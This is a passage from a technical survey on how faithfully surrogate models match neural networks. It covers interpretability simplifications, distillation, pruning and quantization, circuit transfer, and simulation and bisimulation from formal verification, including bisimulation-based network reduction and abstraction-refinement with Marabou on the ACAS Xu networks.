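Friedman and colleagues then trained four-layer transformers, with four attention heads per layer, to predict the next character in Java functions with brackets nested at most three deep. They simplified one head at a time by projecting its keys and queries, then measured how often the simplified model agreed with the original on characters the original predicted correctly. Agreement was consistently higher on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go.

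The gap was small for spaces and Java keywords, which are often predictable from the surrounding characters, and largest for words that had appeared earlier in the function. Projecting one head from 64 directions to 16 reduced agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the unseen languages. This head seems to find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what followed it. Because agreement on repeated words was already low in Java, measuring fidelity separately for each type of prediction would have revealed the problem without testing new languages.

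Deeper nesting in Java produced no visible gap in fidelity. Friedman and colleagues suggest that in human-written code, other nearby features also indicate which bracket comes next. They also found no gap when networks trained to turn instructions such as "turn thrice" into actions were tested on new combinations with the verb "jump". Networks that generalise well on this task represent "jump" much like other verbs, so a simplification fitted to the old verbs probably fits the new combinations too. New inputs need not reduce fidelity if the network represents them much like familiar ones.

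### Why agreement falls

Friedman and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the sample used to fit the surrogate may not show directions that the network needs elsewhere. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, put a version of this into mathematical form. Let h be the network's activations on new inputs and Π a projection onto r directions. The mean squared error of the projection is L(Π) = E‖h − Πh‖². If Π* is the best such projection for the new inputs, then

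L(Π) − L(Π*) ≥ (γ/2) ‖Π − Π*‖²,

where γ is the difference in mean squared activation between the r-th and (r+1)-th strongest directions. As long as γ is positive, a projection fitted to old inputs loses accuracy whenever the new inputs favour different directions.

This bound concerns how well a projection reconstructs activations, not whether it preserves the output. Friedman and colleagues' other explanation is that a feature may account for little of the activations' size and still matter for generalisation. In the bracket networks, whether the depth is odd or even is a prominent feature, while the exact depth is harder to recover from a few directions. The simplified models often attended to brackets whose depth was wrong by two, which keeps the odd–even feature correct. Fitting on more varied inputs would not fix this if the projection still dropped the weak directions. The fitting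 sample also cannot explain the failure of one-hot attention, because that simplification does not use one.

The experiments used small networks and simplified one component at a time. Friedman and colleagues expect that simplifying a whole circuit at once could produce larger gaps.

Two networks can also agree almost perfectly on familiar inputs while following different rules. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to judge whether strings of brackets were valid. In the training data, a network could succeed either by checking the nesting or just by comparing the counts of opening and closing brackets. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings of the same kind, so any two of them agreed on at least 98%. On strings with equal counts but wrong nesting, some networks accepted nearly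 everything and others rejected most of it. Measuring fidelity only on the familiar kind of string would therefore not have revealed that a counting network was a poor surrogate for a nesting network.

Networks whose attention tracked nesting errors on familiar strings usually applied the nesting rule to new ones. But some of these attention patterns worked against the rule, since removing them made networks better at rejecting wrongly nested strings. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues could find such correlations because they had hundreds of networks trained on the same task. An auditor with a single network could not find them this way.

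### Students that do not match their teachers

Distillation, in which a surrogate (the student) is trained to imitate the original network (the teacher), provides older evidence that a surrogate can fail to match the original even without a shift in inputs. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) trained students with the same architecture as their teacher, so a perfect match was possible. On handwritten digits, a small student reached over 99% agreement with its teacher once it had enough extra images. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of photographs in 100 classes, agreement on test images stayed below 80%. When the teacher was a group of five networks, the best of many training recipes reached 86% agreement.

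Some of that agreement did not come from copying. Stanton and colleagues also trained students on the outputs of a different teacher, and these students often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as its own students did. Two accurate classifiers agree wherever both are right, so researchers need a comparison like this before they can attribute a high agreement score to distillation.

Students often failed to match the teacher even on the inputs used to train them. In one experiment, agreement on the training images was 79% after 300 passes through the data and 83% after 5,000. Stanton and colleagues then started the student from a mixture of the teacher's weights θₜ and random weights θᵣ,

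θ = λθₜ + (1 − λ)θᵣ.

With λ at 0.25 or below, training produced a student that disagreed substantially with the teacher. At 0.375, agreement jumped to nearly 100%. A matching student therefore existed, but ordinary training from a random start did not find it. This is a reason to build surrogates from the original network's weights where possible, though a smaller surrogate may lack the capacity to match it exactly.

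*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) again found less than 100% agreement between students and teachers of the same design. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that distillation brought students closer to their teachers than ordinary fine-tuning did, but that closeness correlated only weakly with performance. A student's good test results are therefore poor evidence that it reproduces its teacher.

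### Uneven effects of compression

Compression makes a network smaller by removing weights (pruning) or storing each weight with fewer digits (quantization). Developers usually check that overall accuracy stays about the same. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Hooker, Courville and colleagues examined which classes and images compression affected. They trained 30 networks at each level of pruning to sort photographs from ImageNet into 1,000 classes. For each image, they compared the label that the pruned networks chose most often with the one that the unpruned networks chose most often.

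| Compression | Accuracy | Classes affected unevenly | Images with a new most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% of weights removed | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% removed | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% removed | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% removed | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit weights | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit fixed-point | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |

A class counts as affected unevenly if its accuracy changed significantly more or less than the overall accuracy. At the significance level Hooker and colleagues used, about 50 of 1,000 classes would qualify by chance, so the results for 30% pruning and 16-bit weights are close to noise, but the 637 classes affected at 90% pruning are well above that number. At least roughly 2,000 images are relabelled even with 16-bit storage, and the number rises to 10% of the test set at 90% pruning.

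The relabelled images were hard even for unpruned networks, which classified about 40% of them correctly, compared with 77% of all images. People who inspected a sample found that 44% of the relabelled images required a choice between closely related classes, versus 9% of the other images. Heavy pruning also made networks more sensitive to changes to the images. Networks with 90% of their weights removed were 40% less accurate than unpruned networks on images with one kind of added noise, but only 8% less accurate on images with altered brightness. Two models must disagree on any image that only one of them classifies correctly, so the difference in their accuracy sets a minimum for how often they disagree. Hooker and colleagues pruned during training from random starting weights, so their results compare populations of networks and do not measure how well a pruned network matches a single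 original.

### Larger language models

Tests on larger language models mostly find the same unevenness, although many measure accuracy rather than agreement with the original model. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) removed half the weights of Qwen3-8B. Its accuracy at answering questions in its own words fell by 1.1 percentage points in English and 21.3 in Swahili, so testing only in English would have missed almost all of the damage.

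Fidelity on multiple-choice questions does not carry over to free answers, even when the questions are the same. Wen and colleagues tested a pruned model on questions that the original model answered correctly both in its own words and as multiple choice. For 39% of these questions in Swahili and 12% in English, the pruned model could still pick the right option but no longer produced the answer unaided. The answer was usually still near the top of its list of likely outputs. Across all languages, accuracy fell from 46.9% to 37.8% when the model gave its single most likely answer, but the chance that a correct answer appeared among ten random attempts fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%. The same pattern appeared in two other model families.

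Overall accuracy can change little even when many answers change, because newly right answers offset newly wrong ones. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) reports that Dutta and colleagues found quantization switched 5% to 13.6% of answers between right and wrong while accuracy fell by less than 2%. For example, if 7.8% of answers become wrong and 5.8% become right, accuracy falls by two points. Longer outputs diverge further, and *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) found that most quantized models departed from the original model's wording less than a quarter of the way into a response.

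It is harder to predict which inputs compression will affect most. Older results on images point to rare and difficult cases, but *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) cites a test of eleven compression methods on three language models in which the models lost a larger share of their accuracy on questions about popular entities than on questions about rare ones. An auditor therefore can't assume that a compressed model stays accurate on common inputs.

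Circuits provide a test closer to interpretability practice. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, found circuits for one version of a task and tried them on another version with different wording, complexity or subject matter. They kept 5% of the connections between a model's components and scored each circuit by

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅)),

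where m is the model's average preference for the correct answer over a wrong one, G is the full model, C is the circuit alone and ∅ is the model with every component disabled. A score of 1 means that the circuit preserves the full model's average preference.

Of 136 pairs of task versions, circuits transferred in both directions in 43, in only one direction in 86, and in neither direction in 7. Larger models did not clearly do better. Circuits transferred in both directions in 3 of 10 pairs for GPT-2 Small, 26 of 66 for Llama-3.1-8B and 14 of 60 for Qwen2.5-7B. In one task, the model was given a list of objects in boxes and had to output what a given box contained. A Qwen circuit found on questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. But circuits for continuing a repeated sequence transferred in every pair tested.

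If the fitting sample is the problem, refitting on the new inputs should help. Lim and colleagues tried this with sparse dictionaries, which rewrite a layer's activations as combinations of a few learned directions. They adjusted each dictionary on about 2,000 activations from the new kind of text, then measured how much the model's prediction error changed when the dictionary's reconstruction replaced the real activations. On prompts designed to provoke false statements, the adjustment reduced this change from 0.047 to 0.001 for one GPT-2 dictionary, but only from 0.065 to 0.060 for Llama-3.1-8B. Their main results cover only shifted text, so they show how much fidelity refitting recovers but not how much was lost in the shift.

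Fitting on a broader sample from the start can make a circuit's score hold across tasks, but Rai and colleagues' results suggest that the circuit may then combine separate mechanisms. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit found on addition problems scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on the task of recalling objects in boxes. A circuit of the same size found on an equal mixture of both tasks scored 0.92 and 0.70. But 98% of its connections also appeared in at least one of the circuits found on a single task, and some appeared in only one. The mixed-task circuit had therefore probably combined two mechanisms, and a reader who took it for a single mechanism would be wrong about the network.

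## Simulation and bisimulation in formal methods

An experiment tests a surrogate only on the inputs someone tries. Researchers in formal methods wanted conclusions about every possible run of a program, so they looked for relations between two systems that would let a proof about one apply to the other. Robin Milner introduced simulation in handwritten memos in 1970 and 1971. As *where simulation came from* (2025) describes, he noticed that programmers often store data in an efficient but unnatural form while thinking of it in a natural one. He matched the states of the real program with those of the ideal program in the programmer's head, and showed that if the ideal program is correct, so is the real one.

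### Transition systems

A labelled transition system consists of a set of states, a set of labels and a set of transitions. Each transition leads from one state to another and carries a label, and s –a→ t means that the system can move from s to t by a step labelled a. Sangiorgi (2012), in *An Introduction to Bisimulation and Coinduction*, uses the example of an office drinks machine. In a simplified version, the machine waits for a coin in state P1, offers tea and coffee in state P2, and returns to P1 after serving either:

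P1 –coin→ P2, P2 –tea→ P1, P2 –coffee→ P1.

The machine breaks, and the office buys a new one:

Q1 –coin→ Q2, Q1 –coin→ Q3, Q2 –tea→ Q1, Q3 –coffee→ Q1.

After a coin, the new machine moves to Q2, where only the tea button works, or to Q3, where only the coffee button works, and the customer cannot influence which. Both machines allow the same sequences of events, a coin followed by a drink, over and over, so no one could tell them apart from sales records alone. But a customer who wants coffee gets stuck at the new machine if it moves to Q2.

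### Matching one step at a time

A relation R between states is a simulation if, whenever s R t and s –a→ s′, there is a state t′ such that t –a→ t′ and s′ R t′. A state t simulates s if s R t for some simulation R. One system simulates another if, for every initial state of the second, the first has an initial state that simulates it.

The old machine simulates the new one. To show this, pair Q1 with P1, and pair both Q2 and Q3 with P2. The new machine has four transitions, and each needs a match:

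| Current pair | Step of the new machine | Matching step of the old machine | Next pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1, P1 | coin, to Q2 | coin, to P2 | Q2, P2 |
| Q1, P1 | coin, to Q3 | coin, to P2 | Q3, P2 |
| Q2, P2 | tea, to Q1 | tea, to P1 | Q1, P1 |
| Q3, P2 | coffee, to Q1 | coffee, to P1 | Q1, P1 |

Every next pair is already in the relation, so the check is complete. It examines only single steps, but the result holds for runs of any length. Girard and Pappas (2007), in *Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems*, note that for finite systems, checking a simulation takes polynomial time and is much easier than checking directly that one system allows every sequence the other does.

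The new machine does not simulate the old one. When the old machine moves from P1 to P2, the new one has to move to Q2 or Q3. But P2 offers both drinks, and neither Q2 nor Q3 does.

A bisimulation is a relation R that meets the condition in both directions. Whenever s R t, each state can match every step of the other, and the next states are again related by R. Two states are bisimilar if some bisimulation relates them, which is not true of the two drinks machines. *Symbolic Models for Nonlinear Control Systems* (2007) credits the notion to Milner and David Park, whose paper appeared in 1981. *Origins of bisimulation and coinduction* (Sangiorgi, 2011) reports that logicians and set theorists found it independently at about the same time.

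Bisimilar systems can have different numbers of states. For example, one machine might start in B1, move to B2 on a coin, and return to B1 on tea. Another might start in C1, move to C2 on a coin, to C3 on tea, and back to C2 on the next coin. The bisimulation pairs B1 with C1, B2 with C2, and B1 with C3. The third pair is needed because the machines are in B1 and C3 after tea.

Two systems can simulate each other without being bisimilar. Suppose the original drinks machine develops a fault, so that a coin sometimes leads to a state that offers only tea. The working machine simulates the faulty one, because P2 offers both drinks and can match either state the faulty machine reaches after a coin. The faulty machine simulates the working one, because it can match every coin step by moving to the state that offers both drinks. These simulations relate different pairs of states, and no single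 relation works in both directions. When the faulty machine moves to the tea-only state, the working machine can only move to P2, which also offers coffee, and the tea-only state cannot match that.

### Properties of every run

The useful direction is for the surrogate to simulate the original, which makes the surrogate an over-approximation. Clarke, Grumberg and Long (1994), in *Model Checking and Abstraction*, build such surrogates from an abstraction map h that sends each state of the original to a state of the surrogate. The surrogate has a transition from h(s) to h(s′) whenever the original has one from s to s′, and h(s) is an initial state whenever s is. Pairing each s with h(s) therefore gives a simulation.

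For any run s₀, s₁, s₂, … of the original, h(s₀) is an initial state of the surrogate, and each step from sₙ to sₙ₊₁ guarantees a surrogate step from h(sₙ) to h(sₙ₊₁). By induction, the image h(s₀), h(s₁), h(s₂), … is a run of the surrogate. If the original could reach a bad state, the surrogate could reach the image of that state. So a proof that the surrogate never reaches the image of a bad state also proves that the original never reaches a bad state. The proof covers exactly the runs that start from the initial states used in the construction.

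Clarke and colleagues prove the same for every property that can be written in a temporal logic, a language for describing how states change over time, using "on all runs" but not "on some run". They use induction on the structure of the formula. If a property holds on all runs from h(s), it holds on the images of all runs from s, and by the induction hypothesis it also holds on the runs from s themselves.

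Claims that something is possible do not transfer this way, because the surrogate may have runs that the original lacks. "After paying, a customer can choose coffee" is true of the old drinks machine and false of the new one, even though the old one simulates the new one.

Clarke and colleagues verified a circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers. They replaced one factor and the result with their remainders modulo m, for m = 5, 7, 9, 11 and 32, and proved for each m that the circuit either signals an overflow or gives a result with the correct remainder. These five numbers share no factors and their product is 110,880, more than the 65,536 values a 16-bit result can take, so the five remainders together determine the result. The proofs took under 30 minutes on a 1990s workstation, while checking the same statements on the full circuit was impractical.

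But a circuit that always signalled an overflow would also pass this test. To rule that out, Clarke and colleagues used another surrogate, which keeps only the number of binary digits in each value. The product fits if the two factors have at most 16 digits in total, and overflows if they have at least 18. With 17, the digit counts don't determine whether an overflow should occur. One original may need several surrogates, each preserving the information needed for one conclusion.

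### Spurious counterexamples

A property that fails in the surrogate may still hold in the original. In *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*, Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues illustrate this with a traffic light that cycles from red to green to yellow. The surrogate merges green and yellow into one state, "go", which can lead to itself, because green leads to yellow, or to red, because yellow leads to red. The real light always turns red again, but the surrogate has a run that stays in "go" forever. Such a run is a spurious counterexample, a violation in the surrogate that the original cannot produce. The six safe aircraft networks that Xiang and Shao's method could not prove safe are a similar case.

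Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues built a procedure around this weakness. A program checks the property on a small surrogate and, if it finds a violation, tries to reproduce the same run in the original. If it succeeds, the violation is real. Otherwise it finds the shortest initial part of the run that the original cannot reproduce, splits the last surrogate state in that part into smaller groups of original states, and repeats the check. For the traffic light, splitting "go" into green and yellow restores the original system. Finding the split that adds the fewest states is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method is known, so the program uses a reasonably good split instead. On a Fujitsu chip design with about 500 memory elements, which the researchers' existing tools could not verify, it found a subtle error after three refinements.

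### What bisimilar systems have in common

Hennessy and Milner characterised the properties that bisimilar states share in a 1985 paper. In the version of their logic used by Montesi, Peressotti and Rademaker (2026), in *Hennessy-Milner Logic in CSLib, the Lean Computer Science Library*, formulas combine "true", "false", "and" and "or" with two operators. The formula ⟨a⟩φ holds at a state if some step labelled a leads to a state where φ holds. The formula [a]φ holds if every step labelled a leads to such a state. For the drinks machines,

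⟨coin⟩(⟨tea⟩true ∧ ⟨coffee⟩true)

says that a coin can lead to a state that offers both drinks. It holds at P1 but not at Q1.

Bisimilar states satisfy the same formulas. The proof is again by induction on the structure of the formula. Suppose s R t and s satisfies ⟨a⟩φ. Then s has an a-step to some s′ where φ holds, and t has a matching a-step to some t′ with s′ R t′. By the induction hypothesis, φ holds at t′, so t satisfies ⟨a⟩φ. For [a]φ, we start from an arbitrary a-step of t and match it with an a-step of s, which requires the other direction of the bisimulation.

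The converse also holds if each state has only finitely many next states for each label. Suppose s and t satisfy the same formulas, but s has a step labelled a to some s′ that t cannot match. Then for each state t₁, …, tₙ that t can reach by a step labelled a, some formula φᵢ holds at s′ and fails at tᵢ. So ⟨a⟩(φ₁ ∧ … ∧ φₙ) holds at s and fails at t, which contradicts the assumption. Applied to P1 and Q1, this construction produces the formula about both drinks. Montesi and colleagues proved both directions in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. *Library-Grade Modal Logic* (2026) extends the result to systems whose states carry facts of their own, if bisimilar states carry the same facts.

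Repeating the matching step pairs each run of one system with a run of the other. Bisimilar systems therefore agree on branching-time properties, which can combine "on all runs" with "on some run". Any violation found in a bisimilar surrogate also occurs in the original system. Grumberg (2022), in *Abstractions and Reductions in Model Checking*, distinguishes this strong preservation from the weak preservation that a simulation gives, where properties proved of the surrogate hold for the original but violations may not.

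Strong preservation requires an exact surrogate, which Clarke, Grumberg and Long found generally allowed very little reduction. If the only questions concern all runs, mutual simulation is enough. Dams, Grumberg and Gerth, in *Generation of Reduced Models for Checking Fragments of CTL*, report that two systems satisfy the same formulas of this kind exactly when they simulate each other, and that merging states that simulate each other gives smaller models than bisimulation does. For such questions, the working drinks machine could replace the faulty one. But the formula [coin]⟨coffee⟩true, which means that coffee is available after every coin, holds only for the working machine.

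### Systems with probabilities

When a system moves at random, matching the possible steps is not enough, because the probabilities matter too. In 1991 Larsen and Skou defined a probabilistic bisimulation as a way of sorting states into classes such that any two states s and t in the same class satisfy

Σ P(s, a, u) = Σ P(t, a, u)

for every label a and every class C, where both sums run over the states u in C and P(s, a, u) is the probability that a step labelled a leads from s to u. Suppose one machine jams after 10% of coins. Another has two kinds of jam, with probabilities of 4% and 6%, and nothing can happen after either. The two kinds belong to one class, and the total probability of entering it is 10% for both machines, so the machines are bisimilar if they are otherwise alike. *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction* adapts this idea to neurons by adding up the weights that arrive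 from each class.

If a third machine jams after 10.01% of coins, it is not bisimilar to the others, although telling them apart reliably would take tens of millions of coins. Probabilities estimated from data are also rarely exactly equal. *An intrinsic characterization of approximate probabilistic bisimilarity* (van Breugel, Mislove and colleagues, 2003) argues that approximate bisimilarity is more realistic for probabilistic systems and more feasible to compute.

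### Systems with real-valued states

Exact relations are also too strict for systems whose states are real numbers, such as temperatures, positions or a network's activations. Measurement noise or a rounded constant makes outputs differ slightly, and any difference breaks an exact match. Girard and Pappas therefore relax the requirement on outputs and keep the step-by-step matching. A relation R is an approximate bisimulation with precision ε if, whenever s R t,

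- the outputs at s and t are at most ε apart, and
- each of s and t can match every step of the other, with the next states again in R.

With ε = 0 this is exact bisimulation for systems whose states have outputs.

Suppose a heated part's temperature above that of the room, x, halves every minute, and a surrogate computes y with a small constant error:

x′ = 0.5x,  y′ = 0.5y + 0.01.

If the two systems start from the same temperature, their outputs differ after one minute, so they are not exactly bisimilar. We can instead relate x to y whenever |x − y| ≤ 0.02. After one step, the gap is |0.5(x − y) − 0.01|, which is at most 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. The next states are therefore also related, so a gap that starts within 0.02 stays within 0.02 at every later step, and the relation is an approximate bisimulation with ε = 0.02. If temperatures doubled each minute instead of halving, the gap would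 keep growing and no fixed ε would work.

The margin rule now applies to whole runs. For the heated part, a proof that y stays below 29.98 shows that x stays below 30. Error bounds add across successive simplifications, so if a first surrogate is within ε₁ of the original and a second is within ε₂ of the first, the second is within ε₁ + ε₂ of the original.

### Deterministic systems

The new drinks machine fails to match the old one because inserting a coin can lead to two different states. This cannot happen in a deterministic system, which has one initial state and at most one next state for each state and label. Two deterministic systems are therefore bisimilar exactly when they have the same observable behaviour.

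To see why, suppose that two deterministic systems allow the same sequences of labels and produce the same outputs along them. Relate s to t whenever the same sequence of labels leads to s in one system and to t in the other. If s has a step labelled a, the first system allows the sequence extended by a, so the second system must allow it too. Because the second system is deterministic, the original sequence leads only to t there, so t must also have a step labelled a. The extended sequence leads to both next states, so they are related too. The same argument works in the other direction, so the relation is a bisimulation.

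Girard and Pappas extend this result to the approximate case. The smallest precision at which two deterministic systems are approximately bisimilar equals the largest gap between their outputs over all sequences of labels.

A neural network with fixed weights is deterministic. We can treat its input as the first label and each layer as a further step. If an observer sees only the final output, two such networks with the same number of layers are bisimilar over a domain exactly when they give the same output for every input in it. The smallest ε for which they are approximately bisimilar is the worst-case gap between their outputs over that domain. The same reduction applies to a language model that samples its words, because the observer can see the text so far, which determines the probabilities of the next word.

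Bisimilarity in this sense therefore provides no information about mechanism. For example, suppose networks A and B each take inputs x and y, which are 0 or 1, and output 1 if the inputs differ and 0 otherwise. With φ(h) = max(0, h), network A computes φ(x + y) − 2φ(x + y − 1), while network B computes φ(x − y) + φ(y − x).

| x, y | Hidden values in A | Hidden values in B | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
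| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Pairing the hidden states in each row gives a bisimulation, because both members of each pair lead to the same output. But A counts how many inputs are 1, while B checks which input is larger. Someone who studied B as a surrogate for A would predict every output in the domain correctly but misdescribe how A computes it. The outputs can also differ outside the domain. For example, when both inputs are 0.5, A outputs 1 and B outputs 0.

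A relation can support a claim about mechanism only if it also constrains the intermediate states. One way is to treat some hidden values as outputs that must match. Another is to require an abstraction map from the hidden states of the original to those of the surrogate, but no such map exists between A and B in either direction. A's hidden values are the same for the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), where B's differ, so a map from A to B would have to send one state of A to two states of B. B's hidden values are the same for (0, 0) and (1, 1), where A's differ, which rules out a map from B to A. Causal abstraction also requires that the two systems still correspond after someone changes their internal values.

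## Reducing a network with a guarantee built in

A surrogate can be built from the original network's own weights, in steps that either preserve the output or change it by a known amount. This gives it a built-in guarantee, whereas with most surrogates someone has to measure or prove afterwards how closely they match the original. In *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction*, Pavithra Prabhakar builds such a surrogate by applying bisimulation to the neurons inside one network.

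### Bisimulation on neurons

Sort the neurons of every layer into groups. For a neuron t and a group S in the layer below, the pre-sum is the total weight that arrives at t from S:

PreSum(S, t) = Σ W(s, t), summed over the neurons s in S,

where W(s, t) is the weight of the connection from s to t. The grouping is a bisimulation if any two neurons in the same group have the same activation function, the same bias and the same pre-sum from every group in the layer below.

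The individual weights may differ. Prabhakar's example is a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons. Two neurons in the second hidden layer receive input from the same pair of neurons in the first, one with weights 1 and 3 and the other with weights 2 and 2. Both have a pre-sum of 4 from that pair, since 1 + 3 = 2 + 2.

The quotient network has one neuron for each group. Each neuron takes its bias and activation function from any member of its group, and the weight between two groups is the pre-sum from the lower group to any member of the upper one. In the example, a single connection of weight 4 replaces the four connections between the two pairs.

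To see why the output stays the same, suppose that within each group of one layer, all neurons have the same activation, and call it v(S) for group S. A neuron t in the next layer then computes

φ(Σ W(s, t) v(s) + b) = φ(Σ PreSum(S, t) v(S) + b),

where the first sum runs over neurons and the second over groups. The right-hand side is the same for every neuron in t's group, so those neurons also share one activation. It is also exactly what the merged neuron computes in the quotient network. If the two networks match at one layer, they therefore match at the next. They match at the input layer, where each input is a group of its own, so by induction they match at the output.

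In the example, the upper two neurons can merge only because the lower two always have the same activation. If both lower activations are 5, the upper neurons receive 1·5 + 3·5 = 20 and 2·5 + 2·5 = 20. If the lower activations were 5 and 6, the upper neurons would receive 23 and 22.

This guarantee covers every possible input, unlike the one Ashok and colleagues prove for merging neurons. It also covers the internal steps, because each merged neuron has the same activation as every neuron it replaces. There is therefore an abstraction map from the original network's hidden states to the quotient's, and any activation read in the quotient network is also the activation of the corresponding neurons in the original.

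### Finding the smallest quotient

Prabhakar's algorithm first puts all the neurons of each layer in one group, then separates those with different biases or activation functions. It then looks for a group T whose members' pre-sums over some group S in the layer below are not all equal, and splits T into sets with equal pre-sums. It repeats this until no such pair of groups remains. As printed, the algorithm also leaves all the input neurons in one group, which would guarantee equal outputs only when all the input neurons have the same value. For the guarantee to hold for all input values, each input neuron should start in its own group.

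The algorithm never separates two neurons that some bisimulation keeps together. Suppose it were about to do so because their pre-sums from S differ. S is a union of groups of that bisimulation, so the pre-sums from at least one of those groups must differ too, which contradicts the definition of a bisimulation. The result is therefore the coarsest bisimulation, the one with the fewest groups. For a network with n neurons and m connections whose quotient has q neurons, the running time grows at most as q(m + n log n).

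The smallest quotient may not be the smallest network with the same output. The definition compares only weights and biases, so it can miss neurons that behave identically for another reason. For example, φ(2x) is always twice φ(x), so a neuron that takes φ(x) with weight 2 always agrees with one that takes φ(2x) with weight 1. Their pre-sums differ, however, so the algorithm does not merge them. A more serious limitation is that the weights of a trained network rarely add up to exactly equal totals. Prabhakar notes that for many networks an exact bisimulation merges few neurons.

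### Allowing small differences

Prabhakar therefore defines a δ-bisimulation, in which the biases and pre-sums within a group may differ by up to δ. The quotient then depends on which member supplies the weights, and its output can differ from the original's. If k is the number of layers after the input, the worst-case gap is at most

ε = b((2a)^k − 1)/(2a − 1).

Here a is the number of neurons in the widest layer times the largest absolute weight, for activation functions such as φ that never enlarge the difference between two inputs. The other constant is b = (pLM + 1)δ, where p is the largest number of groups in a layer, M is the largest absolute value of an input, and L is an upper bound on how much any number of layers, starting from the first, can magnify a difference between inputs.

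The (2/a)^k in the published formula is a misprint for (2a)^k. The proof bounds the gap after layer i by εᵢ = 2aεᵢ₋₁ + b, starting from ε₀ = 0, and summing the terms gives (2a)^k. The proof also uses LM as an upper bound on the activations. This fails for some networks with biases, because their activations can be large even when every input is zero. In those cases, a separately computed upper bound has to replace LM.

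A small example shows how loose the bound is. For x between 0 and 1, let

f(x) = φ(0.8x) + φ(x) = 1.8x.

The two hidden neurons have incoming weights 0.8 and 1, so they can merge with δ = 0.2. If we keep the weight 1, the quotient is g(x) = 2φ(x) = 2x, and the true worst-case gap is 0.2, at x = 1. In the bound, a = 2 because the widest layer has two neurons and the largest weight is 1. With p = 1, L = 1.8 and M = 1, b = 2.8 × 0.2 = 0.56. With k = 2, the bound is 0.56 × 15/3 = 2.8. This is 14 times the true gap and larger than the whole range of f, so the bound is too loose to support any conclusion.

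Part of the excess is avoidable. The factor of 2 allows for the spread of activations within a group, but the step from one layer to the next uses only the gap between the two networks. Dropping the factor lowers the bound to 1.68. Most of the remaining excess arises because the formula allows for mismatched biases and pre-sums at every layer, although only the first layer here has a mismatch.

The bound becomes much looser in deeper networks. The ACAS Xu networks have six hidden layers of 50 neurons and an output layer, so k = 7. If no weight exceeded 0.5, a would be 25 and the formula would multiply b by about 1.6 × 10¹⁰. A bound of 0.1 would then require b to be below 10⁻¹¹. Even without the factor of 2, the multiplier would be about 250 million. The formula assumes that every neuron passes on the largest possible error and that these errors never cancel. Computing the gap for a finished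 pair of networks can give much tighter bounds, such as Xiang and Shao's bounds of at most 0.18 for their safe ACAS Xu networks.

There may also be no single best way to merge neurons, because a coarsest δ-bisimulation need not exist. Suppose three neurons have incoming weights 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, and δ = 0.2. The middle neuron can merge with either of the others, but all three cannot merge because the outer two differ by 0.4. The two possible quotients have the same size, and neither grouping contains the other. A program therefore has to choose merges using a heuristic. Prabhakar leaves such heuristics to future work and reports no experiments, so the paper does not establish how much either version would shrink a trained network.

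### Merging so that the output can only rise

Many conclusions concern only one side of a threshold. To prove that a network's output never exceeds c, we only need a surrogate whose output is never lower than the network's and never exceeds c. The size of the gap between the two outputs doesn't matter. This relationship corresponds to simulation, because if we let the surrogate produce any value up to its own output, its possible outputs include the network's.

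Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, build such surrogates for networks that use φ and have one output. Adding a few neurons can often turn a property of several outputs into a property of one. They first split each hidden neuron into at most four copies. Each copy's outgoing weights all have the same sign, and raising its activation either always pushes the output up or always pushes it down. Each copy keeps all the original neuron's incoming connections, and the outgoing connections are divided among the copies, so the network's output does not change.

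Two neurons of the same kind in the same layer can now merge. The merged neuron's outgoing weights are the sums of the old ones. For neurons that push the output up, each incoming weight is the larger of the two old weights, and for neurons that push it down, the smaller. One of the paper's examples merges

8φ(4x − y) + 4φ(2x − 3y) into 12φ(4x − y).

At x = 1 and y = 0, the output rises from 40 to 48. Taking the larger weight raises the sum only if x and y are not negative. This is true of outputs of φ, but network inputs that can be negative need to be shifted first.

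Merging as much as possible leaves at most four neurons in each hidden layer, and the result may be too crude to prove a true bound. In the earlier example, merging φ(0.8x) and φ(x) gives 2x, which proves that f never exceeds 2.1. f also never exceeds 1.9, but the surrogate fails to prove this because it reaches 2 at x = 1. The original network outputs only 1.8 there, so the counterexample is spurious.

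Elboher and colleagues then refine the surrogate, following the procedure that Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues developed for transition systems. They run both networks on the spurious counterexample and look for an original neuron whose activation and incoming weight both differ strongly from those of the merged neuron that replaced it. They then split that neuron off, which gives a surrogate whose output lies between those of the old surrogate and the original network. The process must end because enough splits produce a network equivalent to the original.

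Elboher and colleagues tested this on the 45 ACAS Xu networks with Marabou, a program that proves properties of neural networks or finds counterexamples. They checked two properties of each network, with a limit of 20 hours per query. Marabou settled 58 of the 90 queries with merging and 35 without it. On queries that both versions settled, the median time fell from 63,671 seconds to 1,045.

On a second set of 900 queries, which tested whether small changes to an input could change the network's advice, merging cut the median time from 15 seconds to 0.026 seconds. However, it settled only 805 queries, while Marabou alone settled 893.

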